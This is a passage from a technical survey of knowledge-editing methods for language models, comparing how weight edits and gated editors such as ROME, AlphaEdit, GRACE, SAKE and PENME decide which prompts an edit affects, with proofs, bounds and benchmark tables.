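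ROME's success rates on a larger test set were higher than these similarities might suggest. The edited model gave the new answer for about 61% of rephrased subjects, 13% of shuffled ones and 90% of prompts with a long context. If most rephrasings receive less than 0.4 of the change, that must often be enough to produce the new answer. Yan and colleagues found that output vectors are much longer after an edit than before it, which is a likely reason. A longer $v_*$ lets the edit affect distant rephrasings, but also distant keys unrelated to the fact.

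They searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for such keys. For the subject "Michael Jordan", the closest unrelated key came from a passage ending "assists. Kobe", with a whitened similarity of 3,898.8. For "BMW Z3", it came from a passage ending "The Toyota Celica", with 3,570.2. These scores are hard to interpret because they don't report each subject's score with itself. If Jordan's score with itself were near the average of 11,008 that the dimension implies, the passage about Kobe Bryant would receive about 35% of any edit to Jordan, comparable to what many rephrasings of "Michael Jordan" would get. A subject with an unusual key would have a higher score with itself, so the share would be smaller.

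### Moving the keys instead of the boundary

Yan and colleagues' remedy, the Robust Edit Pathway (REP), changes the keys before they reach $W$. A small network computes a correction for each token's key, and a gate decides whether to apply it:

$$\hat{k} = k + f_{\text{gate}}(k)\, f_{\text{proj}}(k)$$

They train the small network for ten steps to move the keys of rephrased and shuffled subjects towards $k_*$ while keeping $k_*$ in place. The keys that receive most of the change are then those the network maps into the half-space. These keys no longer form a half-space themselves, so the simple proofs above don't apply to them.

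The table gives the CounterFact results for rephrasings and orderings that were not in the network's training data. EMMET is a method related to ROME.

| Model and method | Rephrased subjects | Shuffled subjects | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, ROME | 62.6% → 75.5% | 13.7% → 28.7% | 96.1% → 94.6% |
| LLaMA-2, EMMET | 60.9% → 82.9% | 16.5% → 42.5% | 93.8% → 92.2% |
| Qwen2, ROME | 62.7% → 75.6% | 18.1% → 65.4% | 95.6% → 91.0% |
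| Qwen2, EMMET | 70.5% → 89.2% | 30.0% → 87.1% | 92.5% → 76.4% |

The gain on rephrased subjects is large enough to matter in practice. The headline gain of 66.4 points, however, is for shuffled subjects whose orderings the network had trained on. Yan and colleagues note that a shuffled name doesn't keep its meaning, so it isn't clear that a model should give the new answer there. They also claim that REP lowers locality by less than 1.6 points, which is true of their LLaMA-2 results but not of those for Qwen2. With EMMET on Qwen2, REP raised the share of related facts damaged by the edits from 8% to about 24%. Moving more keys into the half-space seems to have included unwanted ones.

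### Preserving a subspace of keys

ROME leaves a key alone only if it happens to fall in the slab. AlphaEdit, a method that Fang and colleagues published in 2025, chooses the preserved keys first. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, restate how it works. An editor collects the keys of knowledge to preserve as the columns of a matrix $K_0$ and computes the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. Those with an eigenvalue of practically zero are directions that the preserved keys don't use. If $U_0$ holds these eigenvectors, then

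$$P = U_0U_0^\top$$

keeps the unused part of a key and removes the rest. AlphaEdit allows only weight changes of the form $\Delta P$. A preserved key $k$ has $Pk = 0$, so $\Delta Pk = 0$ however large $\Delta$ is. Here, the preserved set is a subspace containing the listed keys and everything that can be built from them by adding and scaling.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the preserved keys all lie along the first axis, like (4, 0). Then $P$ keeps only the second coordinate, and for a single edit without regularisation the fraction becomes $\rho(k) = k_2$.

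| Key | Fraction with ROME | Fraction with AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the edited key | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| (1, 1) | 0.75 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| (−1, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (4, 0), a preserved key | 1 | 0 |

AlphaEdit leaves the activation (4, 0) unchanged, but it applies half the change to (−1, 0.5), which ROME didn't affect. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the subspace, and outside it an edit may affect activations that ROME would not.

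The guarantee is also slightly approximate in practice. Real keys tend to have at least a small component in every direction, so the editor must treat eigenvalues below some cutoff $\theta$ as zero. The squared changes to the outputs for the keys in $K_0$ add up to at most $\theta$ times the squared size of the weight change. This bound grows with the weight change, which may become larger over a long series of edits.

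Raising the cutoff gives each edit more room but weakens the protection. Lowering it enlarges the preserved subspace, and if the Eiffel Tower's key lay entirely inside that subspace, no permitted change could alter where the model places the tower. Liu, Zhang and colleagues object that this kind of projection leaves too little room for edits. Their method, ManiEdit, applies a strict projection only to protect earlier edits. For everything else, it penalises changes along each direction in proportion to how strongly ordinary keys use that direction.

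Suresh and Hariharan reran AlphaEdit, confirmed its main scores after 2,000 edits, and then continued to 10,000 edits. Efficacy is the share of edits for which the new answer is more probable than the old one.

| Model | Specificity before editing | Specificity, 2,000 edits | Efficacy, 2,000 edits | Efficacy, 5,000 edits | Efficacy, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 89.5% | 69.0% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
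| Llama3.2-3B | 87.1% | 66.5% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT2-XL | 78.1% | 66.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 83.4% | 75.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

Specificity had already fallen by 8 to 21 points at 2,000 edits, when the method otherwise looked almost perfect. This is consistent with the theorem, because the keys of the test prompts may lie outside a subspace computed from a fixed sample of other knowledge. At 5,000 edits, all four models chose between the old and new answers at about chance. GPT-J's recovery at 10,000 edits is strange, and Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether it was real or an artifact of the evaluation.

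They also tested AlphaEdit on newer models. It worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8% efficacy and a drop in specificity of only 4 points. On Gemma-2 its efficacy was 45%, and they suspect the cause is a normalisation step that Gemma-2 applies to the MLP's output. With such a step, the change reaching the next layer would no longer be proportional to $\rho$. On Phi-3 the efficacy was 49%, but the unedited model already ranked the false answer above the true one 46% of the time, which suggests a fault in the setup more than a weakness of the projection.

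A long series of edits may not need a projection. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies editors that remain stable over 20,000 edits by normalising each update with running statistics and penalising large weight changes.

### What the layers above the edit do

The fraction $\rho$ describes the output of one matrix, but the gap for "Rome" depends on every later layer and on the keys at every other position in the prompt. To extend a proof from the matrix to the answer, a verifier would have to pass the whole half-space, or some bounded part of it, through the rest of the model. GPT-J has 28 layers, so an edit at layer 5 leaves about 22 above it. Verifiers that support attention have handled GPT-2 medium only for tiny regions.

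Editing a later layer leaves less to verify, but the edit generalises less well to rephrased questions. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, applied ROME to different layers of GPT-J and asked rephrased questions about the edited fact. The model gave the new answer 92.5% of the time after an edit at layer 5, 89.6% at layer 10, 72.5% at layer 15 and 31.7% at layer 20. They hypothesise that the keys of rephrased prompts drift further from $k_*$ in deeper layers. Another possible cause is that an edit at layer 20 leaves few attention layers to carry the change from the subject to the end of the prompt.

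He and colleagues also inserted the same fact into several layers at once, which gives each rephrasing more than one half-space to fall into. With six edited layers, the model gave the new answer to 97.5% of the rephrased questions, but specificity on CounterFact fell from 76.3 with layer 5 alone to 17.0, and the generated text became repetitive. Editing several layers also makes the geometry less simple, because the edit at layer 5 changes the activations that reach layer 8 and therefore the keys there. Only the lowest edited layer keeps the original model's keys.

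### From activations back to prompts

A guarantee about a set of keys holds for every prompt whose key lies in that set. Checking whether a prompt's key is in the set takes only a run of the model up to the edited layer and one evaluation of $\rho$. An editor would also like to list the prompts whose keys lie in the set, to see whether "The CN Tower is in" is among them.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that, for almost all starting weights and after ordinary training, different prompts give different activations at the last token. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two prompts with the same activation. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt from the activations at all its positions in one layer. Each activation depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so SIPIT can try candidates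 for the first token until one gives the matching activation, then do the same for the second, and so on. In a test on GPT-2, it recovered every 20-token prompt exactly, in 28 seconds on average.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a slower search that optimises a vector for each token before committing to it. They recovered between 66.9% and 97.5% of ten-token prompts from GPT-2, depending on how many candidates they checked for each token. In their comparison, the most accurate setting took 27.5 seconds per token, while SIPIT took 0.65 seconds and made no errors.

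These algorithms start from activations that a real prompt produced, but a half-space consists almost entirely of points that no prompt produces. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) calls those points holes. The embedding gap therefore exists in deeper layers too. When Mishra and colleagues added a vector to activations and ran SIPIT on the result, it found no matching prompt. Inverting random points from a half-space would fail in the same way. The edited key $k_*$ is probably a hole too, because it is an average of several prompts' keys. If so, ROME's exact condition, $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, holds at a point that no prompt reaches.

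SIPIT also requires the activations at every position, whereas a half-space restricts the key at just one. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the last activation alone identifies the prompt in principle, but they leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt to future work. Their algorithm tolerates errors in an activation up to half the distance between the two closest candidates for the next token, because the prefix and the activation then still determine a single token. A target region large enough to be useful must contain keys from many prompts, so there is no single prompt to recover.

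The practical alternative is to search a large body of text, as Yan and colleagues did for unrelated keys. This yields real prompts ranked by how much of the edit they receive, and a person can check the top few hundred for mistakes. The search can't rule out other affected prompts, including ones nobody has written yet.

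## Can a gate decide which inputs an edit applies to?

A rank-one weight edit adds some fraction of its change to almost every activation. A gate replaces that sliding fraction with a yes-or-no test. The editor leaves the original weights alone, stores the edit beside them, and runs the test on every input. If $g(x) = 1$ means that the test accepts input $x$, the edited model is

$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} f_{\text{new}}(x) & \text{if } g(x) = 1 \\ f(x) & \text{if } g(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

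With a gate $g$, the target region is the set of inputs the gate accepts, $A = \{x : g(x) = 1\}$. Inputs outside $A$ run only on the original weights, so their outputs stay exactly the same. This guarantee needs no verifier and holds for a model of any depth. Checking whether a prompt belongs to $A$ takes one run of the gate.

The proof doesn't show that $A$ is the right set. A gate that accepts no inputs preserves all of the model's original behavior, and the theorem holds for a gate that accepts every prompt about Paris as well as for one that accepts only questions about where the Eiffel Tower is.

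### A stored activation with a radius

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, built the gate from a distance. To make an edit, GRACE runs the faulty prompt up to a chosen layer and stores the activation at the last token as a key $k_i$. It then trains a replacement for that layer's output, usually with 100 steps of gradient descent, until the model gives the corrected answer. Each key also gets a radius $\varepsilon_i$. When a new prompt arrives with activation $h$, GRACE finds the nearest key and uses its stored replacement if

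$$\lVert h - k_i \rVert < \varepsilon_i$$

The original layer runs as usual when a prompt falls outside the region. The region is a ball, but prompts of any length can fall inside it because the activation at the last token combines information from the whole prompt.

Later edits can change the region an earlier edit covers. Suppose the starting radius is 1 and a rephrasing of the Eiffel Tower prompt lies 0.9 from that edit's key, so it gets the new answer, "Rome". A second edit then changes the Louvre's location to Madrid, and its key lies 1.6 from the first. Two balls of radius 1 would overlap, and the answers differ, so GRACE sets both radii to half the distance, 0.8. The rephrasing at 0.9 now gets "Paris" again. If the second edit's answer had also been "Rome", GRACE would have enlarged the first ball to radius 2 instead of adding a key.

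Hartvigsen and colleagues made 1,000 corrections to a small question-answering model, and 137 keys were enough to cover them all because the balls had been enlarged. The model's score on its original question set fell from 0.72 to 0.69. Questions outside every ball keep their original answers, so the whole loss must come from unrelated questions that landed inside one. A larger starting radius makes edits more general but also increases this interference.

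### A trained classifier, or the centre of many wordings

SERAC, the method in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), learns from examples which inputs an edit applies to. It keeps a list of edits and trains a scope classifier to estimate the probability that a stored edit applies to a new input. If the classifier puts the input in scope of any edit, SERAC retrieves the most probable one and passes it, together with the input, to a separate "counterfactual" model, which writes the answer. Otherwise the base model answers. One version of the classifier reads the edit and the input together, and another compares an embedding of each, which takes less compute. A trained classifier can in principle learn that the word "not" matters, but the set of inputs it accepts has no simple shape that anybody could describe in advance.

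*SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) also uses a ball, but centres it on many wordings instead of one. A language model such as GPT-4, or a person, writes sentences that the edit should affect, with 100 paraphrases per edit for CounterFact. If a prompt's representation lies within $\varepsilon$ of the centre of these sentences' representations, SAKE applies a linear map to the model's last hidden activation. The map is chosen so that activations leading to the old answer take on the mean and spread of those leading to the new one.

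On the first 150 CounterFact edits, increasing SAKE's radius $\varepsilon$ made it accept more rephrasings but also more unrelated prompts, so generality (success on rephrasings) rose and specificity (success on unrelated prompts) fell. With the chosen radius of 6.75, SAKE reached 84.9% generality and 84.5% specificity over 2,000 edits with GPT2-XL, and 82.0% and 85.6% with LLaMA 2-7b. The radii used on another dataset were 5.5 and 5.3, so a good radius for one set of edits doesn't carry over to the next.

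Prompts that name the edited subject but ask something else about it were harder. After an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location, "The Eiffel Tower was designed by" would be such a prompt. The output stayed the same for only 58.4% of these prompts with GPT2-XL and 56.9% with LLaMA 2-7b. Scialanga and colleagues attribute part of their low scores to inconsistencies in the dataset. But the output can't change when the gate rejects a prompt, so the gate probably accepted many of the prompts that failed.

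### When the wrong prompt is the nearer one

A radius can separate rephrasings from unrelated prompts only if the rephrasings are closer to the key. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues tested whether they are in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (2025). From each of 500 CounterFact records, they made a triplet of the edited prompt, a paraphrase, and an unrelated prompt with similar wording. For "The twin city of Pittsburgh is", the paraphrase might be "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" and the unrelated prompt "The twin city of Portsmouth is". They took a model's vector for each prompt at every layer and counted how often the unrelated prompt was closer to the edited prompt than the paraphrase was.

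In most models, the first layer did badly and the other early layers did best. The share of wrong orderings rose again in the middle layers and fell slightly towards the final layers. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that information about each token stays fairly separate in the early layers, and that attention then blends it across the prompt.

At the second layer, which Rizwan and colleagues chose for their own method, the unrelated prompt was closer to the edit than the paraphrase was in 46% of triplets for T5-small, 10% for GPT2-XL and 11% for Llama-2-7b. In those triplets, any radius misclassifies at least one of the two prompts. Each edit was tested with only one paraphrase and one unrelated prompt, so the share of edits with at least one such conflict among all their rephrasings must be higher. The figures don't transfer exactly to GRACE, because for models without a dedicated sentence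 token Rizwan and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens, while GRACE uses the last token's vector.

Some benchmarks can hide how hard it is for a gate to tell paraphrases of an edit from unrelated prompts. In CounterFact, both kinds of prompt share about as many words with the edit, with average overlap scores of 0.31 for paraphrases and 0.29 for unrelated prompts. In zsRE, where the unrelated prompts are randomly drawn questions, the scores are 0.32 and 0.08, and almost any distance measure can tell the two kinds apart.

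### Learning a better distance

Rizwan and colleagues' remedy, PENME, passes the activation through a small two-layer network, the projector, before measuring distance. For an edit and another prompt at distance $d$ after projection, the training loss is

$$\tfrac12 d^2 \ \text{ for a paraphrase}, \qquad \tfrac12 \max(0,\, m - d)^2 \ \text{ for an unrelated prompt or another edit}$$

Training pulls paraphrases toward the edited prompt and pushes unrelated prompts out to a margin of $m = 40$. At distance 10, a paraphrase adds 50 to the loss and an unrelated prompt adds 450. Beyond 40, an unrelated prompt adds nothing. The share of 500 held-out triplets in which the unrelated prompt was closer than the paraphrase fell to 6.4% for T5-small, 2.8% for GPT2-XL and zero for Llama-2-7b.

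Each edit's radius is the distance of its farthest training paraphrase plus a constant $\tau$. The constant is added because unseen paraphrases tend to lie a little farther out than those in training, while unseen unrelated prompts tend to lie a little closer in. Raising $\tau$ trades locality for generality, as raising $\varepsilon$ does in SAKE.

With 2,000 CounterFact edits in Llama-2-7b, PENME accepted 90.6% of held-out paraphrases for the right edit and rejected 86.9% of unrelated prompts. GRACE rejected 99.7% of the unrelated prompts but accepted only 0.2% of the paraphrases. SERAC accepted 65.1% of the paraphrases and rejected 37.2% of the unrelated prompts. The comparison somewhat favors PENME, because its projector was trained on other paraphrases of the same edits, while GRACE mostly ran with a software library's default settings. A radius too small for Llama's activations would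 produce GRACE's scores.

A fairer test is to train the projector on 2,000 other CounterFact records and then freeze it. With Llama-2-7b, this lowered acceptance of CounterFact paraphrases from 90.6% to 81.8% and left locality unchanged. The same projector did much worse on zsRE, where locality fell from 98.7% to 71.6% and paraphrase acceptance fell from 96.6% to 79.2%. What the projector learns about meaning seems to depend partly on how its training dataset phrases facts.

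Some lexical bias may also remain. The unrelated prompts that wrongly triggered an edit in Llama-2-7b had a word overlap of about 0.27 with that edit, compared with 0.10 for those that PENME rejected. Rizwan and colleagues attribute these errors to the unequal radii, which are large for some edits. The two explanations are compatible, because a large radius causes the most errors when it takes in unrelated prompts worded like the edit.

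### A bound on accidental triggers

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, derived a limit on how often other prompts set off a gate. Their method corrects the answer to one specific prompt. It takes the activation at the prompt's last token in one layer and scales it to length 1, which gives a vector $t$. A single detector neuron then compares $t$ with the scaled activation $\varphi$ of each new prompt. In its simplest form it computes

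$$\alpha\,\big(\langle \varphi - t,\ t\rangle + \theta\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a large positive constant and $\theta$ a small threshold. The result is positive only if the cosine between $\varphi$ and $t$ exceeds $1 - \theta$. Their setting of $\theta = 0.005$ requires a cosine above 0.995, which means an angle under 5.7 degrees or a distance under 0.1. The condition describes a half-space, but all the scaled activations lie on a sphere, so the half-space cuts off only a small cap. Sutton and colleagues note that GRACE's distance test comes to the same thing once the activations have equal length.

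The bound depends on the intrinsic dimension of the activations. If $x$ and $y$ are the activations of two prompts drawn independently from a distribution $D$, the intrinsic dimension at level $\delta$ is

$$n(D, \delta) = -1 - \log_2 P\big(\langle x - y,\ y\rangle \ge \delta\big)$$

For vectors of length 1, $\langle x - y, y\rangle$ is their cosine minus 1. The dimension is therefore high when two random prompts rarely have similar activations, and each halving of that chance adds one to it. The theorem states that

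$$P(\text{a random prompt triggers the edit}) \le 2^{-\frac12\left(1 + n(D,\ 2\theta(\theta - 2))\right)}$$

Substituting the definition into the right-hand side gives the square root of the probability that two random prompts have a cosine similarity of at least $1 - 4\theta + 2\theta^2$. For $\theta = 0.005$, this threshold is about 0.98.

The simple detector triggers the edit when a prompt lies within an angle $a$ of $t$, where $\cos a = 1 - \theta$. If a random prompt triggers the edit with probability $p$, two independent random prompts both trigger it with probability $p^2$. Two prompts that both trigger it lie within $2a$ of each other, so their cosine is at least $2(1-\theta)^2 - 1 = 1 - 4\theta + 2\theta^2$. Therefore $p^2$ can't exceed the chance that two random prompts are at least that similar.

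If the intrinsic dimension is 20, the bound on the rate at which other prompts set off the detector is about 0.0007, or one prompt in 1,400. A bound of one in a million requires a dimension of 39. The theorem covers one edit at a time, and adding up the bounds for 1,000 edits at dimension 20 gives a nearly useless 0.7. The true rate can be far lower. Sutton and colleagues inserted 1,000 corrections from each of two datasets, one at a time, into Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and the non-transformer model Mamba. In the middle and later layers, virtually no other prompt in the dataset set off a detector. More did in the early layers, as expected from their low intrinsic dimension.

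The theorem assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution $D$ whose dimension was measured, and in practice that dimension is estimated from a sample. The bound applies to prompts drawn at random from $D$, so it doesn't protect any particular prompt. If prompts about the locations of other Paris landmarks make up one in 100,000 of $D$, every one of them could trigger the Eiffel Tower edit without violating a bound of one in 1,400. The bound also doesn't limit how often the edit misses prompts it should cover. Sutton and colleagues intend to change the response to a single prompt, so they don't count it as a failure when a rephrasing keeps its old answer.

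Writing the detector into an existing layer only approximately preserves the model's behavior on other prompts, because it overwrites one of the model's neurons and the usual smooth activation functions don't return exactly zero. The alternative, a "jet-pack" block, adds new neurons that return exactly zero for rejected prompts. It also had extremely low false-trigger rates in tests with 1,000 and 4,000 corrections at once.

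### Gated editors in 2026

Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, put the gate inside one MLP layer and train it on paraphrases, unrelated prompts, and prompts about the same subject with a different relation. Each edit has a vector $v$, a threshold $\tau$ and a steepness $\alpha$, and for a normalised activation $\bar h$ the gate value is

$$g = \frac{\max\big(\sigma(\alpha(v^\top \bar h - \tau)) - 0.001,\ 0\big)}{0.999}$$

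where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Subtracting 0.001 makes the gate exactly zero whenever $\alpha(v^\top \bar h - \tau)$ is below about −6.9. Above that point the gate opens gradually, so part of the edit can enter.

In a test on held-out subjects, the learned vectors scored 0.998 at separating rephrasings from same-subject prompts, where 0.5 is chance, while raw activations scored 0.64. But the finished editor's generality was only 21.7% to 47.2% across three models and three datasets, with locality between 98.1% and 100%. In a sample of 256 CounterFact cases, the average gate value was 0.860 for the original prompts and 0.057 for rephrasings. Removing the step that sets the thresholds lowered locality by 96.5 points and slightly improved generality. Li and colleagues conclude that a threshold can keep a gate closed on the wrong inputs, but can't open it for paraphrases that the learned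 vector doesn't match.

*Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026) trains a small network to score each activation between 0 and 1, and adds the edit only when the score exceeds a threshold.

*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that some recent models already contain. These models look up a learned vector for each short run of tokens (an n-gram) in the text, and EngramEdit changes only those vectors. A changed vector has no effect unless its n-gram appears, so a person can tell whether an input is in the acceptance set by reading it. This set is close to the one defined by the rule "contains the string 'Eiffel Tower'", with the same false inclusions and omissions. As with ROME, the later layers have to work out which relation the prompt asks about. EngramEdit succeeded on 97.0% of unseen CounterFact rephrasings, though these generally repeat the subject's name. Specificity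 was 85.2%, compared with 86.8% before editing. Short n-grams occur in many unrelated texts, so the method penalises changes to their vectors more heavily.

*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) presents INLAY, which compares a sentence embedding of the query with the stored edits. Its gate accepts a query only if the best match has high similarity, beats the second-best match by a margin, and there is a sign that the query asks about the stored relation. If the gate accepts, INLAY raises the score of each token of the stored answer in turn; otherwise, the output is bit-for-bit identical to the unedited model's. Singh also tested WISE, a 2024 method that routes some inputs through a separate copy of memory.

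| Editor | Model | Rephrased prompts | Unrelated prompts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Llama-2-7b | 0.2% | 99.7% | Rizwan and colleagues |
| SERAC | Llama-2-7b | 65.1% | 37.2% | Rizwan and colleagues |
| PENME | Llama-2-7b | 90.6% | 86.9% | Rizwan and colleagues |
| SAKE | Llama-2-7b | 82.0% | 85.6% | Scialanga and colleagues |
| ALOE | Llama-2-7b | 28.9% | 98.2% | Li and colleagues |
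| WISE | Qwen2.5-7B | 85.5% | 100% | Singh |
| INLAY | Qwen2.5-7B | 87.8% | 82.3% | Singh |

All the scores are for CounterFact, but they aren't strictly comparable. PENME's scores measure the gate's decisions, while ALOE's require the generated answer to match exactly. The number of stored edits also differs, from 839 for ALOE to 5,000 for INLAY, and each additional edit is one more that an unrelated prompt could trigger. WISE looks best here, but in Singh's test on GPT-J it gave the new answer for only 66.7% of edits. GRACE scored zero in the same test.

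### What happens to accepted inputs

A gate preserves the model's original behavior by construction only on the inputs it rejects, and an accepted prompt may still get the wrong answer. PENME returns a stored string, so every accepted prompt gets the stored answer, whatever the question. GRACE replaces one activation, but later layers still process the rest of the prompt, so a proof for the original prompt doesn't extend to the whole ball.

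The guarantee also requires the gate to stay closed until the model finishes writing. ALOE tests the activation at every token, so its gate might stay closed for a question about Paris and then open halfway through the reply, when the model writes "the Eiffel Tower is in". The gate must also stay fixed as new edits arrive. MELO, an editor that sorts edits into clusters, shifts the cluster centres with new edits. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) reports that more shifts sent more inputs to the wrong stored module and lowered accuracy on both edited and unedited data.

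Formal statements of the task rarely define which inputs the gate should accept. *HoReN* (2026) requires the new answer on the edited prompt and one paraphrase, and the old answer on one unrelated query. A gate could meet that specification for each edit and still misclassify nearly all other inputs.

Evaluations can also fail to reward a gate for rejecting inputs. Singh ran 1,689 queries from three datasets, each with its own edit in storage, and tried every action the system could take. Answering from the original model was never the only action that worked, so a perfect gate did no better than a fixed rule that always used the edit. When Singh removed the relevant edit for half the sample, a perfect gate gained 4.2 points. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts do test rejection, and INLAY's 82.3% comes from them, so Singh goes too far in concluding that current benchmarks can't measure a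 gate's decision.

INLAY's remaining weakness is same-subject prompts, which were also a problem for SAKE, and stricter thresholds didn't always help. On one dataset, Singh raised the required confidence from 0.85 to 0.97 without changing any decisions, because the wrong matches already scored above 0.97. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) found that varying the distance threshold produced the usual tradeoff between locality and generality. It added a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to judge whether a query paraphrases the stored edit, which takes about 16 milliseconds per query.

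## Can a language model or entailment classifier decide which inputs mean the same?

SERAC's scope classifier and the 1.5-billion-parameter judge in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* compare each incoming query with a stored edit. An editor could use the same kind of model earlier, to define the target region before making the edit. Let $x_0$ be the edited prompt, and let $O(x, x_0)$ be 1 if a chosen judge decides that $x$ and $x_0$ mean the same, and 0 otherwise. The region is then

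$$T_O(x_0) = \{x : O(x, x_0) = 1\}$$

A model or a person can judge which prompts mean the same. This judge is called an oracle because its verdict defines "means the same". Unlike a substitution set, the resulting region can contain prompts of any length and structure. Running the oracle once determines whether a given prompt belongs to the region. The oracle can't be wrong about the region it defines, but that region may differ from the one the editor intended.

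### Two-way entailment

Many automatic oracles use textual entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) traces entailment as a task for language software to Dagan and Glickman in 2004. The version now common is natural language inference (NLI), in which a classifier labels a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

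Two sentences pass the two-way test if each entails the other. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" entails "The Eiffel Tower is in Italy", but the reverse doesn't hold, so this pair fails.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used the test to find questions on which a model gives arbitrary answers. They sample ten answers to a question and sort them into clusters. An answer joins a cluster if it and the cluster's first member entail each other, and otherwise it starts a new cluster. In the simplest version, $p_c$ is the share of answers in cluster $c$, and the semantic entropy is

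$$-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" ten times in ten different wordings, and eight of the answers mean Paris and two mean Lyon. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, the highest possible for ten answers. Grouping them by meaning gives two clusters and an entropy of 0.50, which better reflects how much the answers disagree.

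Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average score of 0.790, where 0.5 is chance. Entropy over exact wordings scored 0.691. Semantic entropy pools ten answers, so it can still be useful when a few pairs are misjudged. Such errors matter more when defining a target region, because the edited model must give the new answer on every input in the region.

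### Turning a prompt into a statement

Entailment holds between statements, which can be true or false. Farquhar and colleagues note that "Paris" on its own doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris", but does when it answers the question about France's capital, so they give the classifier the question along with each answer. Missing context can also make a classifier miss an entailment between full sentences. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), an NLI model labelled "However, it was not implemented until 1998" as neutral towards the claim that the programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998. The model hadn't received the preceding sentence, which explained what "it" was.

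"The Eiffel Tower is in" is an incomplete sentence and "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" is a question, so neither is true or false. One way to apply the test is to complete both prompts with the new answer and compare the resulting statements. The statements in the table were completed by hand, and the one for the edited prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome."

| Prompt | Statement | Entails the edited statement? | Entailed by it? | Belongs in the region? |
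|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the Eiffel Tower? | The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. | yes | yes | yes |
| The Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889, is in | The Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889, is in Rome. | yes | no | yes |
| The iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built in 1889 stands in | The iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built in 1889 stands in Rome. | with outside knowledge | with outside knowledge | yes |
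| To see the Eiffel Tower, fly to | To see the Eiffel Tower, fly to Rome. | no | no | yes |
| The Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are in | The Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are in Rome. | yes | no | no |
| The Eiffel Tower is not in | The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome. | no | no | no |

The two-way test wrongly includes nothing here, but it leaves out the prompts with the opening date and the flight, and it includes the one about Gustave Eiffel's iron tower only if the classifier uses outside knowledge. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) argues that two-way entailment is too strict when one text merely adds detail, and it accepts entailment in either direction. That would include the prompt with the opening date, but also the prompt about the tower and the Louvre, for which "Rome" is wrong unless the Louvre moved too.

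Converting questions into statements can also introduce errors. If a program turned "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" into "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", the test would wrongly accept the question, whose answer after the edit should be "Italy". The converter, usually another language model, is therefore part of the oracle.

### Models that write paraphrases

An editor can have a language model write rephrasings of the edited prompt, or have it accept or reject prompts from elsewhere. The rephrasings form a finite list, so the editor can run the edited model on all of them, but the region excludes any prompt that isn't on the list.

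In *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini rewrites each question, and a filter drops rewrites that share 80% or more of their words with the original. A remaining rewrite is kept only if GPT-4.1-mini judges that it asks for exactly the same information and an NLI model scores entailment at 0.75 or higher in both directions. Five annotators checked about 1,250 of the surviving pairs and agreed that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset, asked the same thing.

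This is a good result for false inclusions, but it doesn't measure omissions. Faghih and colleagues call their set a conservative lower bound on the variety of real questions. A model asked to rephrase "The Eiffel Tower is in" will probably produce "The Eiffel Tower is located in" many times before it produces "To see the Eiffel Tower, fly to".

A few bad rewrites can also distort what an experiment measures. Faghih and colleagues counted how often the majority answer across the rewrites differed from the answer to the original question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rate for GPT-4.1-mini fell from 2.66% to 1.35% when a second, newer judge also had to accept each rewrite. For LLaMA-3 8B it fell only from 13.68% to 13.10%. They conclude that loose filtering doesn't explain the instability they found. That seems right for the weaker models, but bad rewrites may account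 for as much as half of the instability in the strongest ones, though the stricter filter could also have removed harder questions.

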